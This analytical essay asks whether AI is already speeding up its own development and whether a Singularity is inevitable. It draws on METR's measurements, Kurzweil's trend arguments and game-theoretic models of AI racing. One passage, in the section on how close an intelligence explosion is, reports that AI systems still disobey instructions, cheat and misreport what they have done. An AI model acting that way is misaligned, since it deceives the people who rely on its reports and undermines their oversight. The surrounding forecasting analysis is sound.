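METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, by testing it on a set of tasks. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people take to complete it. METR found a steady exponential rise in time horizons when it introduced the measure in 2025, and METR (2026) added more tasks in January to keep up with newer models.

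The new tasks soon became too easy for the models, too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, which METR said was at the upper end of what it could measure. To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI often fails. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the suite has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, so a few lucky successes can change the estimate a great deal. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, so the measure can no longer reliably show whether progress accelerated in 2026.

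Longer tasks would fix the measure, but it still would not show what caused the progress. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. It is also unclear how long a time horizon is needed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers, but concluded that nobody knows which horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

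Horizons are far shorter when AI works on real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from figures released by OpenAI and Google that AI succeeds 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview reached four hours at the same success rate.

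Part of the gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. It times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster, which would turn four hours into 24 minutes. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, while real research is often vague. A tenfold difference in human speed cannot explain the whole gap, because Naam finds that estimates for the newest models, based on their test scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

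Naam initially read OpenAI's data for January to July as flat. OpenAI extended the series in November and changed its method, and Naam now says that the horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. This is good evidence that test scores exaggerate what AI can do on its own in a laboratory, but weaker evidence about the pace of research. Researchers will probably give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, so the success rate could stay about the same while AI takes on more of the work. AI can also save people a lot of time without finishing a long task alone.

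The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so its range doesn't depend on the longest tasks in any one set. Exponential progress appears on its scale as a straight line, so a runaway would appear as a line that keeps getting steeper. Since 2024, the index has risen at a roughly steady rate.

Progress did speed up before that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. People developed that method, so the acceleration was real but fails the test for a cascade. Someone could easily mistake the effect of one good human idea like this for the start of self-improvement.

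### Has AI made progress faster?

METR came closest to measuring AI's effect on the pace of AI R&D. It spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic.

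METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In an August report, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, this time in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the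 model's abilities and risks. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its card for another model, Haiku 5.5, before METR added the newer models. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, so the case for a doubling depends quite heavily on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

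*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), then tries to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so with AI's contribution alone the pace would be about 1.7 times the old one, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues reach.

| Source | What it covers | Pace compared with before |
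|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| METR | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR | The same question, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | The part of METR's estimate due to AI | 1.7 |

The figure for all developers is the strongest evidence here against the view that a cascade has begun. METR suggests two possible reasons why it is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Naam's explanation is that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting what others have found, so its progress is weak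 evidence of how fast the best models are improving.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the estimate. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also notes that its figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The ideal comparison would be with an identical company that did not use AI. None exists, so METR looked for other causes of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR's informants said that AI mostly helped people with research and did not yet make many contributions entirely on its own. This is consistent with Anthropic's index, in which AI collaborates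 on far more of the work than it leads.

The timing makes AI a less likely cause of the early acceleration. Progress began to speed up in late 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part early on and thinks AI's share grew later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Benjamin Todd considered it more plausible that the jump in ability with Claude Mythos came from Anthropic training a larger model, perhaps five times the size, than from AI making its researchers much faster.

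Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's could both be true, because METR ruled out only one input, the computing power for training, and a company can also hire more people, buy more data or run more experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

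METR was guessing when it attributed 80% of the increase in pace to AI, and other assumptions give different results. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level but AI caused only half of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.45. With an 80% share, the factor would be 1.24 if the pace actually rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, and 2.6 if it rose to 3 times. All of these would be signs of a cascade, but the lowest would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of research.

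Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Mythos 5. METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, its question framing, and past research showing that people judge such things badly.

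The polls might still be right about individual tasks. In the growth model from earlier in this report, if λ was about 0.2, 12 times the research effort would make progress only 1.7 times as fast, so most of the extra effort would achieve very little. Something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, would then be limiting progress. If the employees are exaggerating, λ could be higher. The gap between 12 and 1.7 matters for the chance of a runaway under either explanation, and we cannot tell from the published data which is correct.

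Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Rosman had warned in August that the companies would at first hold the relevant evidence, and that everyone else would partly depend on what they chose to disclose. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

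### How close is an intelligence explosion?

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group accepts that AI now does a large part of AI research and can complete tasks that take experts hours or days. In some situations, AI also predicts better than experts which research ideas will work. But AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat and misreport what they have done, and GPT-6 fails at some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

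Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains "have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger an intelligence explosion", though newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, whose estimate of the feedback loop depended on very uncertain figures. The agreement of so many well-known researchers is a good reason to take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but it is not a new measurement.

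They also estimate that, after the threshold, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at recent central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress. Each condition is hard to meet. Anthropic, for example, found no AL5 work in August 2026.

Besides diminishing returns, chip shortages and tasks that AI cannot do, Chan and colleagues discuss two obstacles that simple growth models leave out. The first is data. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can learn from its own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check the result, but in biology it may have to wait for an experiment. The second obstacle is training time. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so a company that trained each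 new model from scratch, one after another, could produce at most about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers could think. It could move faster by repeatedly improving the same model, but nobody knows how much improvement that method allows.

METR's report, published two months later, does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A self-sustaining explosion would have to continue with a fixed supply of chips and human staff. METR found that growth in training computing had not sped up, but it did not find that growth had stopped. If Anthropic needed ever more chips to keep up its new pace, AI could be making progress faster without being able to sustain the acceleration by itself. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

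Some forecasters nevertheless changed their minds sharply. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November. After METR's report, they predicted that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Such a surprising result could mean that their model was wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting, though he also expects very rapid progress.

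More data may soon narrow the range. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. OpenAI has released figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. A long series of these figures could show whether progress was speeding up. To find out whether AI was the cause, researchers would also need the figures that Chan and colleagues want companies to report, including spending on staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

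## Do past trends show that the Singularity is bound to happen?

The measurements of 2026 cover a few years at most, whereas Ray Kurzweil argues from a record that goes back to the Big Bang. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls the Singularity the "destiny" of our civilisation and recalls that an earlier book of his presented a future "headed inevitably" towards machines far more intelligent than people. If past trends can show that the Singularity will happen whatever people decide, his argument is the one most likely to show it.

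### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, for example, so progress speeds up.
2. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on developing it, which speeds it up further.
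3. Any single method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limit.
4. A new method then takes over and improves faster than the old one did.
5. The total keeps growing at least exponentially, even though every method in the chain levels off.

His main example is computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes. Speed per dollar grew at an increasing rate, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

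Kurzweil explains the pattern with a small model, which simplifies to:

growth rate of computing power = k · N

Here N is the amount people spend on computing, and k is a constant. In the model, computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and each unit of computing adds the same amount to that knowledge. Computing power grows exponentially if spending stays the same, and faster than exponentially only if spending keeps rising.

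The assumption about knowledge is doubtful because it implies that ideas never get harder to find, and in the chip industry they did. Spending matters even more for the inevitability claim, because companies and governments decide how much to spend. A law that depends on ever higher spending can't show what will happen regardless of their decisions. Kurzweil could reply that computing is so profitable that somebody will always choose to spend more, but that argument would rest on incentives and competition rather than on past trends.

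The law also holds only if a new method is ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil counts at least four such handovers in computing, which is encouraging but a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of success from the track record alone, gives a fifth handover a 5/6 (83%) chance of succeeding, but gives only a 50% chance that the next five will all succeed.

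Even these figures overstate the case for inevitability, because Kurzweil chose computing as his example after it had succeeded. Passenger aircraft became much faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but today's jets fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Engineers did find a faster next method, Concorde, but airlines retired it in 2003 after deciding that it was not worth the money.

### From computers to the universe

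Kurzweil does not limit the law to computers. In Kurzweil (2004), *What's Your Law?*, he applies it to evolution in general: evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use technology to create more advanced technology. *The Singularity Is Near* divides this history into six epochs:

1. Physics and chemistry, when atoms and molecules form.
2. Biology, when DNA begins to store information.
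3. Brains, which process information within an animal's lifetime.
4. Technology, which people design.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, which begins with the Singularity.
6. The spread of intelligence through the universe, until it has reorganised matter and energy everywhere for computation.

The law has to be interpreted very loosely to cover both biological evolution and computing. Engineers look for a new method when they notice that the current one is reaching its limits, but nobody was looking for a successor to single-celled life. Natural selection and laboratory research may both build on earlier results, but that does not mean they obey the same law, or that a trend in evolution can show how long progress in research will continue.

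Kurzweil's dates come from the narrower trend in computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can. By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion-fold by merging with AI.

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he judges that there will be enough machine intelligence by then to transform human life. Nothing in his equations becomes infinite that year, and he says that growth rates will remain finite, though extraordinarily high. Someone else could accept the same curve and choose a different threshold.

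In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes Kurzweil more literally and argues that Kurzweil's reasoning quickly becomes absurd. Kurzweil expected the world to make 20 years' worth of progress, measured at the rate of 2000, in the next 14 years, and then the same amount in seven. If these times kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so successive 20-year amounts would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times shrink more slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

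The more serious problem with relying on past trends is that more computing power does not necessarily bring more intelligence. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.

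In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted that scientists would work out the principles of all the brain's several hundred regions within about 20 years. They have not, but AI has improved enormously through Allen's third route, by training large networks on text and other data. Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore seems far less eccentric now than it did in 2005.

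His other forecasts have a similar record. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, many of his predictions for 2009 had not come true by 2012 but had by 2020. This suggests that he predicts the direction of change better than its timing, but it doesn't show whether the later, much larger steps will happen.

### Who chose the milestones?

To show that acceleration extends beyond computing, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and complex cells, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the Web.

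Kurzweil may have chosen events that fit his trends. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was "stacking the deck", and Kurzweil answered that the trends become clearer as he adds more data points. This is a good answer for the price of computing, because no calculator from 1901 outperforms a computer from 2001 for the same money.

Milestones are less reliable evidence of accelerating change, because someone has to decide what counts as one. Kurzweil's chart has separate entries for primates, apes, hominids, upright walking, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*, but nothing comparable for insects. A history of life centered on beetles would have different milestones and might show no acceleration.

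Kurzweil replied with a second chart that combines 15 lists from other sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It shows the same trend. His personal taste therefore probably did not produce the trend, but combining the lists does not remove a bias they all share. Their compilers worked in modern times and mostly wanted to explain how the world came to be as it is, and people with that aim tend to divide recent history more finely than the distant past. The lists are also not fully independent, since two of them come from Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's main critics.

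### A chart that always points to now

The writer Kevin Kelly describes a stranger problem in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. At both ends of the line, the next milestone came about halfway between the previous one and the date of Kurzweil's book. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about 28 years before the book, and the next milestone came 14 years later.

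If that pattern continues after the Web, the next milestone arrives seven years later, the one after that three and a half years later, and so on, so infinitely many milestones occur by 2005. The blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's chart to the present day and found that it put the Singularity there. Kelly adds that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the Singularity was happening then.

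Kelly's claim about 1800 assumes that a person drawing the line then would have added recent events that seemed important at the time, such as the first balloon flights. With only the older milestones on Kurzweil's list, the line would bend before it reached 1800, because the list has few events from the decades just before that year. It seems very likely that the person would have added recent events, but Kelly's objection then depends on the same bias in choosing milestones.

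Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a logarithmic time axis counting back from the present has no room for the future, so the chart shows only that change accelerated in the past. A forecast needs a chart with a linear time axis, such as his chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones. Even then, he added, we have to make sure that new methods are available to keep the trend going.

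He is right about the chart, but this is a large concession, because it means the billions of years of evolution that make his law seem like a force of nature have no direct bearing on the forecast. The forecast depends on much shorter trends in technology, and holds only if engineers keep finding new methods. This is a reasonable argument that the Singularity is likely, but not that it is bound to happen.

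Kurzweil has a better reply to Kelly's other point, that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and so has no special moment. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. The curve had the same shape when the internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, but this time the growth changed ordinary life. AI could likewise have its largest effects as it passes the human level, without any break in the curve.

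When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader made a related objection, that gradual change can produce a sudden reorganisation, as when cooling water freezes. Kelly appears to have replied, agreeing and saying that such a transition could come "any day now". So the essay is a good argument against using a chart to predict when the Singularity will happen, but it does not weaken I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

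### Do all exponentials level off?

Modis (2011) goes further and argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that the Singularity cannot happen, because every exponential curve in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis then estimates how much growth is left. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee" of the curve, the point where growth begins to look explosive. Modis takes the knee to be the point where an S-curve starts to fall noticeably below an exponential, at about 13% of its ceiling. From there, the total can grow to at most about eight times its size (1/0.13), which Modis rounds to one order of magnitude.

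We can't find the ceiling from early data. At 13% of the ceiling, an exponential runs about 15% above the S-curve, which careful observers might detect. At 1%, it runs only 1% above, and random variation would hide the difference. If growth still looks exponential, we know only that we are at 13% of the ceiling or less, so the total could still grow eight-fold, a hundred-fold, or more.

Modis has also made a forecast that turned out badly. Fisher and Severini (2025) report in *Making AI Inevitable* that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States, the share of people who use the internet is now about 92% and still rising. The comparison is fair only if his figure was also for the United States, which Fisher and Severini do not specify. Modis had also said that the number was notional. Still, this should have been an easy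 case for an S-curve, because the share of a population cannot exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows the maximum for technology as a whole.

People who extend accelerating curves have also been wrong, and by more. Henry Adams extended his law of acceleration from coal to human thought and, according to Fisher and Severini, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. 2025 has passed without this happening. Adams's failure doesn't refute Kurzweil, who has much better data, but it shows that a long, smooth record of acceleration can lead an intelligent person to predict a meaningless date.

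Modis calculated that if the exponential pattern of milestones continued, 2025 would bring more of them than the whole twentieth century, a prediction we can now check. By his reckoning, milestones were already overdue when he wrote.

Kurzweil's own rule is less extreme. He says that the twentieth century achieved the equivalent of 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, it was about 5.7 times as high in 2025 as in 2000, so 2025 alone should have brought more than a quarter of the progress of the entire twentieth century. That century gave us antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear power and the computer. AI improved a great deal in 2025, but it is hard to argue that this matched a quarter of the century's progress. Kurzweil could dispute the comparison because progress has no agreed unit, but then it is also unclear what it means to say that the rate of progress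 doubles every decade.

Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis differ only about how long the curves will take to level off, and this seems mostly right. Both expect each method to reach a limit. Modis thinks the overall trend will soon reach one too, while Kurzweil thinks new methods will delay that for at least another century. To settle the question, we need to know about the methods themselves, such as how much more efficient AI software can become.

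### Two kinds of believer

Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, think disagreements like this one are more philosophical than technical. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them into two groups. Strong transformationalists, including Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, think the change is inevitable. In 1983, Vinge became the first to assert in print that the Singularity was inevitable. Weak transformationalists think the change is only probable, and Fisher and Severini's main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

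The sceptics divide in a similar way. Modis is a weak sceptic, because he accepts long-range forecasts but disputes the shape of the curve. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise it?
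2. How far ahead can we reasonably predict technology?
3. Will technological progress speed up, stay steady or stagnate?

For the third question, they describe three possible worlds, which differ in how quickly innovations and bottlenecks multiply.

| World | What multiplies faster | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | Bottlenecks | Each innovation takes more time and effort than the last |
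| Steady state | Neither | New ideas keep pace with new difficulties |
| Singularity | Innovations | Each innovation makes the next one cheaper and easier |

These worlds roughly match the three cases in the growth model for AI software, where r is below, equal to or above 1. Fisher and Severini cite falling research productivity as evidence against the Singularity world, but in the growth model such a fall does not rule out acceleration.

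Fisher and Severini say that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions. The strong view requires certainty about all three, and they conclude that this certainty relies more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on anything like science.

The charge is partly unfair. Kurzweil uses data and makes dated predictions, some of which have failed, whereas articles of faith usually can't be proved wrong. The questions are also less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. The Singularity hypothesis requires machines that can do research, whether or not we agree to call them intelligent, and we can test whether they do. Economists have begun to estimate r, which bears directly on the third question, though their estimates are still very uncertain. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also expect an intelligence explosion without believing that technology as a whole grows exponentially.

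The charge is much stronger against the claim that the Singularity is certain. No amount of data about the past can guarantee that the next method will work, that r will stay above 1 or that governments will allow the research. Kurzweil fills this gap with confident words such as "destiny", which are not evidence. Some critics think this language sounds religious, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The data show at most that the Singularity is probable, while Kurzweil concludes that it is certain.

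### How likely is a chain of likely steps?

More careful advocates state their conclusions conditionally. Fisher and Severini report that, for Bostrom, a radical transformation of humanity depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions will probably hold but that neither is guaranteed. Chalmers's conclusion also depends on conditions, namely his three premises and the absence of defeaters.

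A conditional argument can be convincing at every step and still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose we think that each of Chalmers's premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. Suppose we also think that there is an 80% chance that no defeater gets in the way. The chance that all four hold is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

Judging by this argument alone, someone who finds every step likely should therefore think the conclusion is slightly more likely to be false than true.

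| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

To be 95% sure of the conclusion, we would need to be almost 99% sure of each step, and few claims about future technology deserve that much confidence.

This method can also make the Singularity seem less likely than it is. Anyone can lower the result by listing more steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. There may also be more than one way to reach superintelligence. If three independent routes each had a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 79%. Muehlhauser and Salamon's comparison with the evolution of eyes relies on this kind of reasoning.

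But the routes are not fully independent, because they all require people to build the AI and nobody to stop them. If there is a 20% chance that governments will impose an effective worldwide ban, the Singularity can't be more than 80% likely, however many technical routes there are. An argument for inevitability has to show that there is no chance of such a ban, and trends in computing don't help show this.

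### What do researchers believe?

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

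AI Impacts asked the question again in 2022, and the median answer was "about even". That is at most a small shift from 2017, when the median lay on the border between "about even" and "unlikely". Both surveys came before AI systems did much AI research themselves, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

People interested in the subject may also be more willing to answer surveys about it. Fisher and Severini raise this problem with earlier surveys that Bostrom used to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In the more recent survey, only 31% of the people contacted replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Fisher and Severini suspect that Kurzweil's ideas had already influenced many of the respondents, in which case the results would partly reflect his forecast instead of testing it. This is plausible, but they offer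 no direct evidence.

Even a perfectly representative survey using the 2017 question would not measure whether researchers believe the Singularity is inevitable. The question was about what would follow if AI did nearly all research, so a researcher could answer "quite likely" and still think people might never let AI do it.

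## Does competition make it impossible to stop?

Past trends do not show that an effective ban on superhuman AI is impossible, but competition might prevent one. Vernor Vinge argued this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He claimed that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

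Fisher and Severini point out that competition was a new element in Vinge's case, which had previously relied on technology alone. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the intelligence explosion and speed explosion that Chalmers described. The label is a little misleading, because competition doesn't make each improvement produce the next one faster. It can make people try harder, which may explain why they would start a runaway process.

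A strong motive is also not enough to make the outcome inevitable. People have to be able to build AI beyond the human level, and Vinge admits that they may not be. If one developer refrains, at least one rival must still be able to build it. And an agreement among all the developers to refrain must be impossible to enforce. Vinge asserts that prohibition would fail, but he says little about how far behind the rivals would be or how anyone might check whether they were complying.

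People who fear AI often make a version of the same argument. An essay in TIME describes their worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, might control the future. On this view, even someone who wishes nobody would build superintelligence has a reason to help build it.

### Everything possible, eventually

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a broader claim that does not depend on a race. He proposes the technological completion conjecture, which is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and the materials available. Funding decisions can change which capabilities come first, but he expects people to eventually obtain the neglected ones too, either by an indirect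 route or because general advances make them easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

This might happen with AI. If the first superintelligence cost $10 billion to train and better algorithms then cut that cost 700-fold, as they did for training a model to match GPT-2, a later one would cost about $14 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A ban on AI research would slow this decline, but chips would probably keep getting cheaper for other reasons, and the ban would become harder to enforce.

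Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the conjecture, and he names two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do, even though research continued in other fields. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is therefore assuming the point in dispute.

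The conjecture also has no deadline, so it could be true even if a ban held for 500 years. And Bostrom stresses that people may obtain a capability without using it. If people learned how to build a superintelligence but never built one, that would satisfy the conjecture without causing a Singularity.

### Does technology leave people a choice?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Jaron Lanier rejects it, arguing that technology does not create itself and that a society that plays down human agency ends up denying people dignity and control over their lives. He is right that people make the decisions, since no company has ever trained an AI model without someone choosing to do it. But the harm that believing in determinism might do is not evidence that it is false. People's choices can also combine to produce something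 none of them wants, as when drivers create a traffic jam.

In a 2015 analysis, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that determinism could be partly true without technology having a will of its own, because economic and military competition can force societies along particular paths. Whether we see choice or necessity depends partly on the scale we study. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year will find plenty of choices, while someone who compares many societies over centuries may find that societies that refused a powerful technology lost out to those that adopted it. Japan's rulers, for example, severely restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and pressed them to open the country.

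This is a better argument than Vinge's because it identifies what would force countries to continue. It also suggests that the pressure would be weak when a country could refuse a technology without soon losing something important. The pressure would also be weak if all the serious competitors refused together, because none of them would fall behind.

### When is it worth racing?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether developers of dangerous AI are in an arms race. She starts with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

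Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. The table gives one player's average result.

| Chance of destruction | Neither builds | Build alone | Both build | Refrain alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

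With these numbers, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, each player should copy the other, so both racing and mutual restraint can last.

Grace invented the numbers, and she notes that human extinction would be much more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If we count extinction as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, mutual restraint can last once the chance of destruction passes about 8%. Grace reports a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. That range includes the 8% threshold, so the field's own estimate doesn't settle which of the two games developers are playing. But a developer who puts the chance at 1% is still playing the original arms race.

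In a more complicated model, the players divide their effort between safety and speed. Grace describes a case in which a rival puts no effort into safety, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. In the model, the other player does better by working only on safety and giving up any chance of winning than by racing, because half the benefit of that work goes to the rival, who is then much less likely to cause a disaster. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace says the models probably aren't very good, but they are enough to show that having a rival does not automatically make racing sensible.

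### Two cases of restraint

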